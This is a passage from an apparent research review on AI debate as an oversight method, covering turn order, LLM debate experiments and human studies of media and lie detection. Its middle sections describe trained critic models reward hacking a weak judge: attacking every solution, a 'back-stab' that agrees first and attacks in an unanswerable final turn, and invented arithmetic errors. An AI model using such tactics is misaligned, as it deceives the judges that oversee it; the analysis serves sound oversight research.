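The sequential format does best because the listener can learn more from a reply than the argument it contains. Under the best rule, if the first debater raises aspect 1, the second can win only by raising aspect 2. If the second debater raises aspect 3 instead, the listener learns that aspect 3 favours the second debater and infers that aspect 2 does not, because otherwise the second debater would have used it. She has now learned about three aspects from two arguments, and the first debater's outcome is 75% likely to be right.

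When the debaters speak simultaneously, neither knows what the other will say, so the listener can't demand a particular reply. Under the best simultaneous rule, ten of the 32 combinations become guessing games that each side wins half the time, so the listener makes five mistakes on average.

Having the last word is no advantage under the best sequential rule. The second debater is right in 16 of the 32 combinations but wins in only 15. The rule burdens the second debater by treating a reply that doesn't address the first debater's point as an admission.

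People seem to share some of this intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing that one television channel was better than another. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally good report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better answer. Glazer and Rubinstein say the point needs more experiments.

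However, the sequential format's advantage depends on an intricate rule. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a debate about five cities, two of them in the Far East, where the listener expects a Far Eastern example to be answered with another one, and any other example to be answered with one from outside the Far East. This rule is easy to state, but it produces seven mistakes, compared with four if the listener heard only one side.

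The comparison also changes if debaters can make claims without proving them. If the first debater claims that three aspects favour their side, and the second wins only by proving one of those claims false, the listener makes no mistakes and has to hear only one proven argument. This is much like an exchange between a proposer and a critic.

### A listener with time for everything

In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) remove the limit on how much a speaker can convey. Each speaker designs a test that can reveal anything from nothing to the whole truth, and the decision maker sees the result. The speakers don't know the truth beforehand and can't fake a result. When they move in sequence, each sees the tests earlier speakers chose.

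Li and Norman prove that a sequential format never produces a more informative outcome than a simultaneous one. When speakers move simultaneously, evidence stays hidden only if no speaker would gain by revealing more. In a sequence, an early speaker may hold back useful evidence because a later speaker would respond by revealing something damaging. The proof assumes that simultaneous speakers don't randomise and can coordinate their tests in any way. Li and Norman point to cases where one of these assumptions fails and the sequential format is more informative.

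Hu and Sobel (2018) reach a similar conclusion in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, where speakers choose which facts to disclose. Full disclosure is a possible outcome when speakers disclose simultaneously, but generally not when they disclose in sequence. Li and Norman note, however, that Hu and Sobel think full disclosure is not always the most plausible of the possible outcomes.

The order of speakers can matter a lot in this model. In one of Li and Norman's examples, a decision maker starts out 80% sure of a claim. If one speaker acts alone, the decision maker has a 60% chance of becoming certain that the claim is true, and otherwise ends up 50% sure. Adding a second speaker who goes last reduces the chance of certainty to 40%, and otherwise leaves the decision maker 67% sure. If the same two speakers swap places, the decision maker always learns the truth.

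Extra rebuttals add almost nothing, because a speaker can put everything into one turn. Li and Norman conclude that strategy alone can't explain why courts and debates allow several rounds of counterarguments. They suggest the reason is speakers' private information or limits on how much a single argument can convey.

### Why the two models disagree

| Assumption | Glazer and Rubinstein | Li and Norman |
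|---|---|---|
| How much one turn can prove | One aspect out of five | Anything, including the whole truth |
| What speakers know at the start | Everything | No more than the listener |
| What speakers want | Opposite outcomes | Any combination of outcomes |
| How the listener decides | By a rule chosen in advance | By what is best given the evidence |
| Better format | Sequential | Simultaneous, or no difference |

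Whether the listener gains from alternating turns depends mostly on how much a debater can prove in each turn. If a debater can prove only one thing, the listener gains by requiring the debater to choose something that answers the opponent. A reply adds nothing if the debater could already have proved everything in an opening argument.

The debaters' aims matter too. Li and Norman show that all the information is revealed if, whenever the decision maker is still uncertain, at least one speaker would prefer full disclosure. Debaters who want opposite verdicts meet this condition. Suppose the judge thinks Alice is 70% likely to be right and would pick her. Bob is certain to lose if the debate stops there, but has a 30% chance of winning if the whole truth is revealed, so he reveals it. In their model, two such debaters with unlimited evidence would reveal the truth to the judge regardless of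 who speaks first.

Real AI debaters have opposing aims, but they get only about a hundred words per turn, and their judges can check only part of what they write. These limits make them more like Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters, which favours sequential turns, provided the judge notices when a reply avoids the point. But debaters can't lie in either model, so neither model can be used to estimate how often a false claim in the final turn would go unanswered, which is the main worry about the last word.

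### Two experiments that seem to conflict

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested simultaneous and alternating turns with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. They expected that the debater who spoke last in the alternating format might have an advantage, since the opponent could not rebut the final argument. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two formats and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

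A year later, Carro and colleagues found a strong bias towards the second debater. They used 145 subjective questions with no answer key, mostly moral dilemmas. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debated each other in every pairing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and each pairing produced 290 sequential debates.

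If the judge had no bias and the debaters were otherwise equal, the second debater should win about 145 of the 290 debates, and would rarely win more than 162 by chance. The second debater won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. That pairing differed because o3 won 76% of the debates, and since the two models took turns going first, its wins came in both positions.

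The two studies measured different things, which could account for much of the conflict. Kenton and colleagues compared judge accuracy, and the correct answer was equally likely to be Alice's or Bob's, so a bias towards Bob would help the correct answer about as often as it hurt it. In the log-odds model, an order bias of 1.0 lowers average accuracy only from 70% to 66%, although the second speaker wins 70% of all debates. With 128 questions per task, chance could easily hide a four-point difference on any one task. Their result is good evidence that format made little difference to accuracy, but weaker evidence that the judge treated both positions equally.

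The tasks also differed. Most of Kenton and colleagues' questions had answers that a judge could at least partly work out or check against quotations. On a moral dilemma, the judge has fewer ways to test the arguments, so the final one could have more influence. Carro and colleagues also used only one judge model, and another might react differently.

In simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues had each model argue both sides and showed the judge the arguments in both orders, collecting 24 verdicts per question. They couldn't swap the order of the arguments in sequential debates, where they changed which model went first and collected 12 verdicts per question.

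### Did the second debater have the easier side?

The way Carro and colleagues assigned sides is another reason for caution. Before each sequential debate, they described a judge whose character clashed with the first debater's views, then asked that debater which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side such a judge would like, and the second debater had to take the other.

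But the actual judge was told to be objective, not to play this character. The first debater had therefore often chosen a position that it rejected when asked directly, leaving its opponent with the position that it believed. For example, one question was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. A debater expecting a corrupt judge might choose to defend taking the bribe, and then lose because a neutral judge finds that position hard to accept.

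Two other findings by Carro and colleagues make this explanation plausible. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. In sequential debates, the judge chose the same side of a question in about 86% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues attribute this largely to the judge's prior beliefs.

A rough calculation shows that the second debater could win more often even if speaking order had no effect. Suppose the judge chooses its preferred side 86% of the time, and the first debater picks the other side in 60% of debates. The second debater then wins 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 57%. Over 290 debates, that is 166 wins, enough to look like a significant order effect. The 60% is only an illustration, but the models did lean towards the imagined judge's side.

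A cleaner test would assign the sides and run four debates for each question and pair of models, so that each model defended each side once in each position. Reporting the second speaker's win rate alongside judge accuracy would show whether speaking order affects who wins, how often the judge is right, or both.

### A critic who agrees first and attacks last

Prompted debaters may not know how to use the last word. Training gives them a reason to learn, and a critic learned to use it in an experiment by Wells and others. Kenton and colleagues discuss that experiment as concurrent work in their 2026 study.

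Wells and others trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, on the harder questions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The same model proposed solutions and criticised them. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each solution was correct. The team compared four ways of rewarding the proposer:

- The judge saw only the proposal.
- The judge saw the proposal and a critique.
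- The judge saw the proposal, a critique, the proposer's rebuttal and a final response from the critic.
- A program compared the answer with the true one.

Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in all four runs. With the weak judge, both debate formats did better than showing the judge only the proposal but worse than training on the true answers.

Meanwhile, in the longer debate format, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, whether or not it had found an error.

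In the longer format, the critic also learned to hide its attack until its final turn, a tactic the team calls a back-stab. It said in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then said in its final turn that it was wrong. The proposer's only rebuttal came between those two turns, so it could not answer the attack.

According to the team, the critic behaved this way because it was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, with no reward for honesty, and because it always spoke last. Both conditions were present in both debate formats, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But the back-stab requires a second turn for the critic, so a shorter debate would have prevented it.

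When Qwen3-30B-A3B also served as the judge, the four runs no longer clearly differed. That judge could already tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly when training began. Like the weak judge, it came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and less often.

### How accuracy rose while the judge got worse

A harsh judge can still reward correct solutions more often than incorrect ones, as in the earlier example of a judge who was right only 48% of the time. Wells and others use a training method that helps the proposer learn from such a judge by comparing eight debates on the same problem and rewarding the proposer for doing better than its own average. If the judge accepts one of the eight solutions and gives it a reward of 1, the average is 0.125. The accepted solution scores 0.875 above average, and each of the others scores 0.125 below. A judge who is equally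 harsh on everything lowers the average without changing which solutions do best.

This protection fails if the judge rejects all eight, because they then all receive the same reward and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. This happens about 6% of the time when the acceptance rate is 30%, and 66% of the time when it is 5%. A critic that keeps getting better at back-stabbing would therefore eventually stop the proposer from improving.

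Kenton and colleagues found a similar result in their 2026 study. They weakened the judge and told both players to mislead it. Later in training, the critic was claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge believed it. The proposer still learned to solve the problems correctly, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate training.

In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic also had the last word but did not ruin the judge's accuracy. The critic had only one turn and a word limit, and the judge was strong enough to check much of the mathematics. The problems were also harder than those Wells and others used. Kenton and colleagues think the model that Wells and others trained could already solve most of its problems at the start of training, which is probably why Wells and others limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

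The results from Wells and others are also preliminary, because they come from one random seed and one set of problems. The team also put more effort into improving the prompts for debate than for the version without a critic. These limitations make the debate formats' lead in proposer accuracy less certain. The evidence for the back-stab is more convincing, because it appears directly in the transcripts and the format gives the critic an obvious reason to use it.

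### Simultaneous closing statements

Wells and others suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time. This would remove the critic's advantage of having read everything the proposer wrote. It would also let the proposer make a last case for its solution after seeing the first critique.

But simultaneous closing statements would not stop the back-stab, in which a critic agrees at first and then attacks in its closing statement. The proposer would have to write its own closing statement without seeing the attack. It might learn to expect one and defend every step in advance, but that would use up words on objections the critic never makes. Both sides would also now have a turn in which they could lie without being answered.

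The proposer could instead have the last word, as in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 runs with a rebuttal. This helped their weakened judge but didn't stop the critic from bluffing. Having the last word protects correct solutions from a final attack, but it also lets a proposer with a wrong answer try to explain away a valid objection. In training, accepting a wrong answer may do more harm than rejecting a correct one.

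### Penalties for spurious critiques

The other repair that Wells and others propose is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, to counter the critic's incentive to attack everything. This requires another turn, because the proposer can't answer an objection that comes after its last reply.

If the same weak judge also decides whether an objection is spurious, the critic can fool it about that as well as about the solution, and the proposer will claim that every objection is spurious. Suppose a false objection raises the critic's chance of winning by 60 percentage points, and the judge recognises it as spurious a quarter of the time. If a win is worth 1, the penalty must exceed 2.4 to deter the critic. If the judge also wrongly penalises one honest objection in ten, then at that penalty the critic loses an average of 0.24 in penalties for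 each honest objection. When pointing out a subtle error would raise its chance of winning by only 20 points, the critic does better on average by not mentioning the error.

The penalty therefore works only if the judge is much better at recognising false objections than at judging solutions. This may be true when the objection is a specific claim that software can test, such as a quotation or a calculation, but it is much less likely when the critic says a proof is "incomplete".

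A milder option is to allow draws, so that a critic who finds nothing wrong doesn't have to attack. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs for their 2026 study, and the results were similar to or worse than those without a critic.

### No new arguments at the end

American policy debate has dealt with the advantage of the last word for decades. The team that proposes a change of policy gives both the first speech and the last. Each team introduces its main arguments in its early speeches, called constructives, and defends and compares them in its later speeches, called rebuttals. Judges are supposed to disregard a new argument in the final rebuttal because the other team has no speech left to answer it.

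This rule targets the back-stab more directly than the other repairs. If the critic says in its first turn that the solution looks correct, the judge ignores its later attack because it is new. The critic therefore has to raise its objection while the proposer can still reply. The judge could go further and treat the critic's initial agreement as a concession. This is close to Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, in which the listener draws conclusions from what a debater failed to say.

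The rule needs an exception that lets the critic point out a fresh mistake in the proposer's rebuttal, even though the objection is new. Policy debaters may likewise answer whatever their opponents have just said. But this exception also lets the critic present a new attack as an answer to something in the rebuttal.

A trained critic would probably also look for other ways around the rule. It could mention several steps vaguely in its first turn, then attack one of them at the end and claim to have raised the point earlier. To prevent this, the judge would need to require each objection to name a specific step and say what is wrong with it. A separate model could compare the final turn with the earlier ones and delete anything new before the judge reads it, but training could then teach the critic to exploit that model's mistakes as well. The rule also causes a problem when the critic finds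 a genuine error late, because the judge would have to accept a solution that the critic could show to be wrong.

A designer could avoid that problem by letting the proposer answer any new objection, however late it comes. The debate would then end only when the critic had nothing new to add. To stop the critic from prolonging the debate indefinitely, the designer could end it at random. If each attack had a 50% chance of receiving a reply, the critic could no longer count on having the last word. But a false attack would still go unanswered half the time, so this would weaken the incentive to save an attack for the end without removing it.

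## Live or delayed, written or spoken: experiments on human communication

Besides the order of turns, a designer has to decide how they reach the judge. She could listen to the debaters live on a call or read statements that arrive over several days. Michael, Khan, Carro, Kenton and their colleagues all ran their debates in writing. Research on people covers the alternatives much better. Psychologists have compared speech with text since the 1930s, and live discussion with delayed discussion since computers made the latter practical.

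Synchronicity is how close an exchange comes to happening in real time. A phone call is highly synchronous and email is not. Bandwidth is how much information a channel can carry. A video call carries words, tone of voice and facial expressions, while a text message carries only words.

Extra bandwidth can give the judge evidence about the claim, such as a diagram or a page of the disputed document, and cues about the speaker, such as a steady voice or a friendly face. Evidence tends to help whichever side is right, but the cues help the judge only if honest speakers look or sound different from dishonest ones. Otherwise they bias the judge towards whoever performs better.

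### Facts that only one person knows

Many experiments on group discussion use a hidden-profile task. The experimenters divide the evidence among the members so that each person's share favours the wrong option, although the evidence as a whole favours the right one. Suppose three people have to choose between two builders, Ash and Birch, based on nine equally important facts.

| | Facts in favour of Ash | Facts in favour of Birch |
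|---|---|---|
| Known to all three members | 0 | 3 |
| Known to one member only | 6 (two each) | 0 |
| What each member sees | 2 | 3 |
| What the group knows altogether | 6 | 3 |

All three members arrive preferring Birch. If they told each other everything, they would choose Ash.

Groups spend more time discussing facts that every member already knows than facts that only one member knows. *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues, 2011) credits this finding to Stasser and Titus, who published it in the 1980s. Probability explains part of it. If each member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, while a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average the group then hears 2.0 facts in favour of Birch and 1.8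 in favour of Ash, so Birch, the wrong option, is still ahead after the discussion.

Debate deals with this problem by giving each option an advocate. If both debaters have read all nine facts and each may present four, the judge hears four for Ash and three for Birch. This works only if the debater defending Ash has the whole file and chooses well from it. When the honest debaters in Khan and colleagues' study repeated a quotation, they wasted space, much as a group wastes time when it keeps returning to what everyone knows.

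However, the members of a hidden-profile group usually want the right answer and have no reason to invent facts. Experiments with such groups can show how a channel affects what honest people manage to pass on, but not how it affects a speaker who wants the judge to be wrong.

### Face to face or by computer

Two reviews cited by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues disagree about whether groups decide better in person or by computer. McLeod concluded in 1992 that computer support improved decisions and made participation more equal. Baltes and others concluded in 2002 that groups communicating by computer made worse decisions than groups that met face to face.

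*An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research* (Fjermestad, 2004) has the largest count of results, covering 145 experiments. The most common result was no difference. Groups that communicated electronically did better in 29.2% of comparisons overall, and in 46.4% when they made decisions through delayed messages. The second figure is the best evidence in the review for letting people take their time, but it is still less than half. The count also gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

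Fjermestad concluded that computer support tended to improve decision quality and depth of analysis. Yet people in face-to-face groups agreed with each other more, finished sooner and thought their work was better. A judge who feels that a live debate went well may therefore have learned less than she thinks.

*Face-to-face versus computer-mediated communication* (Bordia, 1997) reviewed 18 experiments and found that discussions by computer took longer than face-to-face ones, produced more ideas and put less pressure on people to conform. But participants understood the discussion less well, and the evidence on the quality of their work was inconclusive.

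The extra time matters when groups have a deadline, because people who type get through less in half an hour than people who talk. AI debaters don't have this problem, since they can write a turn in seconds. For the judge, text is faster than speech. The longest transcript in Khan and colleagues' main experiments was 900 words, which would take six minutes to hear at 150 words a minute and about four to read at a typical 240.

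*Group task performance and communication technology* reports an experiment that followed the same groups for several weeks. Computer and face-to-face groups did not differ in generating ideas or making decisions, but face-to-face groups did better at negotiation and at problems with a right answer. In some weeks the computer groups did worse because the medium was new to them, while working with new people had no such effect. Experience with the technology mattered more than the type of task. A designer who tests an unfamiliar debate interface on first-time judges could therefore mistake their inexperience for a fault in the format.

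Of these tasks, problems with a right answer are the closest to debate, so the advantage of meeting in person for such problems is worth taking seriously. A German experiment, *Transaktives Gedächtnis, Informationsintegration und Entscheidungsfindung im Medienvergleich*, also supports this advantage. Groups of three tried to solve a criminal case arranged as a hidden profile. The groups that typed exchanged better information, but this didn't make up for what they lost through the constraints of text. Knowing which member knew what helped both kinds of group gather the evidence.

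These losses come from the effort of coordinating a group. Three people who type at once have to work out who is answering whom, and then agree. A judge who reads a debate doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, since the rules fix the turns and she decides alone.

### The software's procedure and the medium

Many of the computer systems in this research carried messages and also led the group through stages, such as listing proposals, commenting on them and choosing among them. They also let everyone type at once. Postmes and Lea point out in *Social processes and group decision making* that comparing these groups with ordinary meetings therefore tests several differences at once. The electronic group has a procedure, its members type, and they may also be anonymous.

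Two reviews help to separate the effect of typing from the effect of procedure. McLeod found that groups using computer systems with a built-in procedure kept more closely to the task. Walther and others reviewed 12 studies of computer communication without a built-in procedure and found no such effect. Postmes and Lea suggest that the procedure, rather than the typing, kept people on task. If they are right, some of the apparent benefits of text come from the format, and a spoken debate with firm rules could have them too.

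Designers of these systems had expected anonymity to help most, because people who can't see who is speaking should feel less pressure to agree with the boss. Postmes and Lea combined 12 studies of anonymity. Anonymous members contributed more, particularly criticism, but their groups did not perform better. In AI debate, assigned sides and a reward for winning already produce plenty of criticism. Hiding a debater's identity could still help if the judge knows which model is usually right, because she might otherwise vote for that model without weighing its argument.

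### Email, calls and meetings

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues tried to reconcile the earlier reviews by distinguishing between sharing unique facts, which only some members had at the start, and sharing openly, which means talking a lot about everything, including what everyone knows. They combined 94 studies covering 5,596 groups and sorted the groups by whether they met face to face, used live tools such as video calls, phone calls and instant messaging, or used slower tools such as email and shared databases.

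They report correlations, where zero means no relationship and one a perfect relationship.

| Comparison | Kind of sharing | Correlation | Studies | Who shared more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower tools and face to face | Unique facts | 0.43 | 6 | Slower tools |
| Live tools and face to face | Unique facts | 0.13 | 11 | No clear difference |
| Slower tools and live tools | Open sharing | 0.42 | 3 | Live tools |
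| Slower tools and face to face | Open sharing | 0.19 | 10 | No clear difference |

People who used email shared more of the facts that only they knew. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues had expected this because a delay gives people time to digest what others wrote, look things up and think before they answer. They had also expected that people who find writing laborious would leave out repetition.

The result varied a lot between studies. The researchers estimate that the true correlation is between 0.02 and 0.83 in most settings, so email may help greatly in one setting and hardly at all in another. Their finding that slower tools reduce open sharing comes from only three studies with 79 groups. When they compared slower tools with face-to-face meetings, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

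The comparison also mixes timing with bandwidth, because email is both slower than a meeting and poorer in cues. When the researchers sorted teams only by synchronicity and pooled all kinds of sharing, fully delayed teams did not clearly differ from face-to-face ones. Teams that combined live and delayed tools shared the most, with a correlation of 0.41 in seven studies. Most participants in the collection were students in laboratories, and the typical group worked together for about 40 minutes, so the teams had little time to develop habits.

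In face-to-face teams, sharing unique facts was more strongly related to performance than open sharing was (0.43 against 0.28), but in virtual teams the order was reversed (0.33 against 0.46). Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues explain this by trust, since people who never meet have few other ways to become a team and so benefit more from ordinary chat.

This second finding should not carry over to debate. The judge doesn't need to form a team with the debaters, and friendly talk that made her trust them could do harm. The result about unique facts is more relevant, because a debater's job is to tell the judge something she doesn't know.

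### Time to think before replying

In November 2013, Strandberg and Berg tested timing more directly in Finland by having 50 people discuss an issue online. Some discussions were live and others delayed, and some participants were anonymous and others identifiable. Delay improved discussion quality the most, and anonymity made little difference.

Everyone took part online, so the result is less likely than those of the email comparisons to reflect a change of medium. But each of the four conditions had only about a dozen of the 50 participants, and people in the same discussion influence each other, so one thoughtful group could shift the result. The experiment also measured how well the discussions met the standards of good deliberation, which people can meet while reaching a wrong conclusion. It could not measure accuracy because participants had no correct answer to reach.

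Media synchronicity theory offers an explanation of when delay should help. It divides communication into conveyance, in which people pass on new information and each recipient works through it, and convergence, in which they agree on what the information means. DeLuca and Valacich (2006), in *Virtual teams in and out of synchronicity*, suggest that email or a bulletin board may suit conveyance and a phone call or meeting may suit convergence. Most tasks need both processes, so the theory implies that people should use a mixture of media, which fits the good results of the mixed teams.

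An opening statement in a debate is mostly conveyance. The judge has to absorb an unfamiliar argument, and she does this best if she can stop, go back and compare passages. Settling the meaning of a disputed word, such as "displacement" in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, is convergence. On a call, the judge could ask each side for a definition and repeat it back until both sides agreed.

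But the theory assumes that the speakers want to understand each other. A dishonest debater gains from keeping a word vague, and in a live conversation the judge has little time to notice that its meaning has shifted. The judge would do better if the debaters discussed definitions live and then had to stick to a written record of that discussion.

### Hard arguments on paper and on tape

The medium also affects how well a judge can follow an argument. In *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, Chaiken (1975) describes an experiment in which students first read about a labour dispute. A company had not paid its workers a Christmas bonus, and their union wanted compensation. The students then read, heard or watched a supposed law student's argument for the company.

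Chaiken wrote two versions of the speech, each with the same three arguments and about 955 words. The easy version had about 20 words per sentence. The difficult one had about 30 and used fancier words, such as "wage accretion" instead of "wage increase". An amateur actor recorded both. Afterwards, 252 students marked their opinion on a 15-point scale. The table shows how far each group moved towards the company's side, compared with students who had read only the background.

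| Medium | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 2.94 | 4.73 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |

The easy speech worked best on video and the difficult one in writing. Differences in comprehension may explain this result. When the language was difficult, people who heard or watched the speech understood less of it, while readers understood both versions about equally well. Readers recalled an average of 2.37 of the three arguments, compared with 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers.

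The readers probably did better partly because they had time to reread. They had seven minutes, the length of the recording, and at 240 words a minute they could have read the speech almost twice, while listeners could not go back to a part they hadn't followed.

Comprehension doesn't fully explain the results, because readers understood the two versions about equally well but were persuaded more by the difficult one. The difference may be chance, or the grander language may have impressed them. If so, writing keeps a judge from losing track of the argument but doesn't protect her from a debater who tries to sound learned.

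These figures show how the choice of medium could change who wins a debate. Suppose the honest debater needs the difficult argument and the liar has the easy one. If the shifts in the table carried over, the honest debater would lead by 1.8 points in writing, but trail by 1.4 points in audio and 1.8 on video. If the liar had the difficult argument instead, the liar would lead in writing. The figures measure persuasion on a question with no correct answer, so they don't show which medium makes judges more accurate.

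It is uncertain whether the honest or the dishonest side more often has the harder argument to explain in AI debate. The honest critic had the harder point to explain in the cubic equation problem, while the liars had the more complicated arguments in the physics debates. Writing still seems better in both cases, because a judge who can't follow an argument probably can't tell whether it is subtle or merely obscure.

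Earlier research that Chaiken reviewed supports the finding on comprehension. In 1952 Beighley tested easy and hard speeches in print and on tape. People understood both better in print, and the advantage was larger for hard material. A skilled speaker narrowed the gap on hard material but did not close it.

### Likeable speakers and convincing footage

Chaiken and her supervisor, Alice Eagly, published an experiment with the same design in 1976, and in 1983 they studied the effect of the speaker rather than the message. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, a textbook chapter by Stiff and Mongeau (2016), reports that a likeable speaker was more persuasive on video than in audio or writing, and an unlikeable speaker was less persuasive on video. Video draws attention to the speaker, so it strengthens the impression the speaker makes.

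Two studies from the 1970s similarly found that live and video presentations helped speakers the audience trusted and hurt those it didn't. Stiff and Mongeau conclude that no medium is more persuasive overall. They also describe work by Braverman, who found that informational messages were more persuasive in writing and personal testimonials were more persuasive in audio, where the listener can hear emotion.

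A speaker's reputation for honesty can help an audience judge whether what they say is true. Likeability is a much poorer guide, and a debater trained to win would learn to be likeable whichever side it had to defend. In the log-odds model, likeability adds to the bias b and does not change the truth advantage t. If both debaters are equally likeable, the bias cancels out, but likeability has still distracted the judge from the argument.

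How much a judge relies on such cues depends partly on how much she cares about the outcome. Chaiken (1980) distinguishes systematic judgement, where people work through the arguments, from heuristic judgement, where they rely on simple signs such as whether they like the speaker. In her experiments, involved readers responded to the number of arguments and not to the speaker's likeability. Responding to the number of arguments is an improvement, but it still favours a debater who supplies many weak ones.

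A speaker's tone may matter less than people fear. The actor in the 1975 experiment delivered each speech twice, once with confident gestures and tone and once without. The audience clearly noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their opinions. However, the experiment used only one actor and one case, and the trend favoured the confident delivery.

More recent evidence also suggests that video has only a modest advantage. Wittenberg, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans, one using 48 political ads and the other 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. Participants watched a video, read its transcript or got neither. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, people were somewhat more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video. Video's advantage over text was a third as large for attitudes and behaviour.

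MIT News also reports that the gap between video and transcript was about as large as the gap between the transcript and no message, so a video moved people roughly twice as far as its transcript did. The video's advantage was small mainly because neither format moved people much. A judge who must choose between two debaters and has no strong opinion beforehand may be easier to move than a voter watching a campaign ad.

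People's greater tendency to believe video is the more serious problem for debate. They rightly treat a recording of an event as evidence, but a system that can generate video can also generate footage of an event that never happened. Footage would need the kind of check that software provides for quotations. Without it, video, the channel with the most bandwidth, would also give a dishonest debater the most room to fabricate evidence.

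### Telling lies by face, voice or transcript

Letting the judge see or hear the debaters may do little to expose liars. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether speakers were lying, usually from a statement of about a minute and without any other evidence. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only about 48% of lies.

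| What the judge could see or hear | Messages judged truthful | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Picture and sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |

People who saw only the picture did hardly better than guessing. Experiments that compared media directly gave the same ranking, with silent video clearly worst, below written transcripts as well. Bond and DePaulo found no significant differences between transcripts, sound alone, and picture with sound. The evidence on transcripts is thinner, with only ten comparisons against silent video, so voice could still have a small advantage over them.

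The proposed explanation is that people stereotype liars as looking tormented, but honest speakers also look tormented when they fear that nobody will believe them. Police officers, judges and others whose work exposes them to lies were no better at telling lies from truths than other people who judged the same messages.

These judges heard one speaker at a time, whereas a debate judge compares two. The difference can be estimated from another of Bond and DePaulo's figures, d′, which measures how much more honest truths seem than lies, in standard deviations of the judges' impressions. The average was 0.24. If a judge compares one honest speaker with one liar and picks whichever seems more honest, her chance of being right is

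$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi(0.17)\approx 0.57$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that her two impressions are independent and vary equally. A 57% chance corresponds to a truth advantage of about 0.27 in log-odds, so manner and wording alone would give the honest side a small lead. Most of what a debate adds has to come from evidence and from an opponent who can answer.

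The medium also affects how trusting people are. They judged 59% of audio-only messages truthful, although about half the messages in most of the studies were lies. They judged transcripts less truthful than videos with sound. This matters little in a debate, because the two sides contradict each other and the judge can't believe both. It matters more in consultancy, where a more trusting judge will accept more wrong answers. Debate could therefore show a larger advantage over consultancy when both are run by voice than when both are run in writing, even if debate itself works no better by voice.

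Conversation seems to increase trust as well. People judged a speaker more truthful when they were talking with the speaker than when they were only watching. Bond and DePaulo think that people are reluctant to imply that the person in front of them is lying. It is unclear whether this makes them less accurate at detecting lies. Comparisons between studies favoured outside observers by about two percentage points, but experiments that tested this directly found no significant difference. A judge who questions the debaters live may therefore be less skeptical of them than one who only watches.

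Delay has a drawback too, since it gives a liar time to prepare. In 15 studies that varied preparation, people were slightly worse at detecting planned lies than unplanned ones, and planned messages seemed slightly more truthful. The effect was about a seventh of a standard deviation.

### Speakers that don't tire

A human liar on a live call has to invent, remember and perform all at once. An AI debater can draft 16 arguments, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and then calmly deliver the best one. Making the exchange live would therefore put much less pressure on a dishonest AI than on a dishonest person. It would mainly strain the judge, who has to listen, remember and decide without a break, while the AI debaters do not tire.

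When people debate, a delay gives everyone more time, but the designer of an AI debate can set each party's time separately. The debaters' thinking time is an allowance of computation, which they may use up in seconds, and the judge can read the result the following week. Research on delayed discussion supports giving the judge time, but it is little help in deciding how much computation each debater should have. A larger allowance might help the honest debater find the decisive passage, or it might help the dishonest one make a false argument more convincing.

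Michael and colleagues hid reply times so that judges couldn't use them to identify the liar. The length of a model's hidden reasoning might be a similar clue, and seeing it could perhaps help a judge decide more accurately today. But if debaters were then rewarded according to the judge's verdicts, they would learn to reason for equally long whichever side they had, and the clue would disappear. Training would also remove any tremor in a synthetic voice or tendency to sound less certain when defending a falsehood, because these would lose debates.

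Training could also teach a debater to use its voice for effect, as it taught Kenton and colleagues' debaters to use bold type and capitals. Emphasis in speech is harder to remove than formatting, because a listener needs some of it to follow a long sentence. The obvious remedy is to have the debaters write and a separate program read both sides aloud in the same flat voice. A judge who prefers to listen, or who can't see the screen, would then hear the arguments without the debaters' own delivery.

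A model judge that reads text can't see the debaters' faces, but it can reread any part of the transcript that fits in its memory. The closest equivalent to a human judge's time is the amount of reasoning the model may do before its verdict. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge and human research on rushed listeners both suggest that cutting a judge's reasoning or time is risky, but the mechanisms differ, and a limit that is harmless for a person could be harmful for a model.

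Testing the channel on human judges would be fairly easy because the same debates can be reused. An experimenter could give finished transcripts with known answers to some judges as text and to others as speech, with the same total time. A third group could read at their own pace. If accuracy fell in the spoken version only when the honest side had the more complicated argument, difficulty following that argument would be the likely cause. To measure how much a warm voice sways judges, the experimenter could record each transcript twice, giving the warmer voice first to the honest debater and then to the dishonest one, and compare how often each side wins.

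## Deliberative polls and panels of judges

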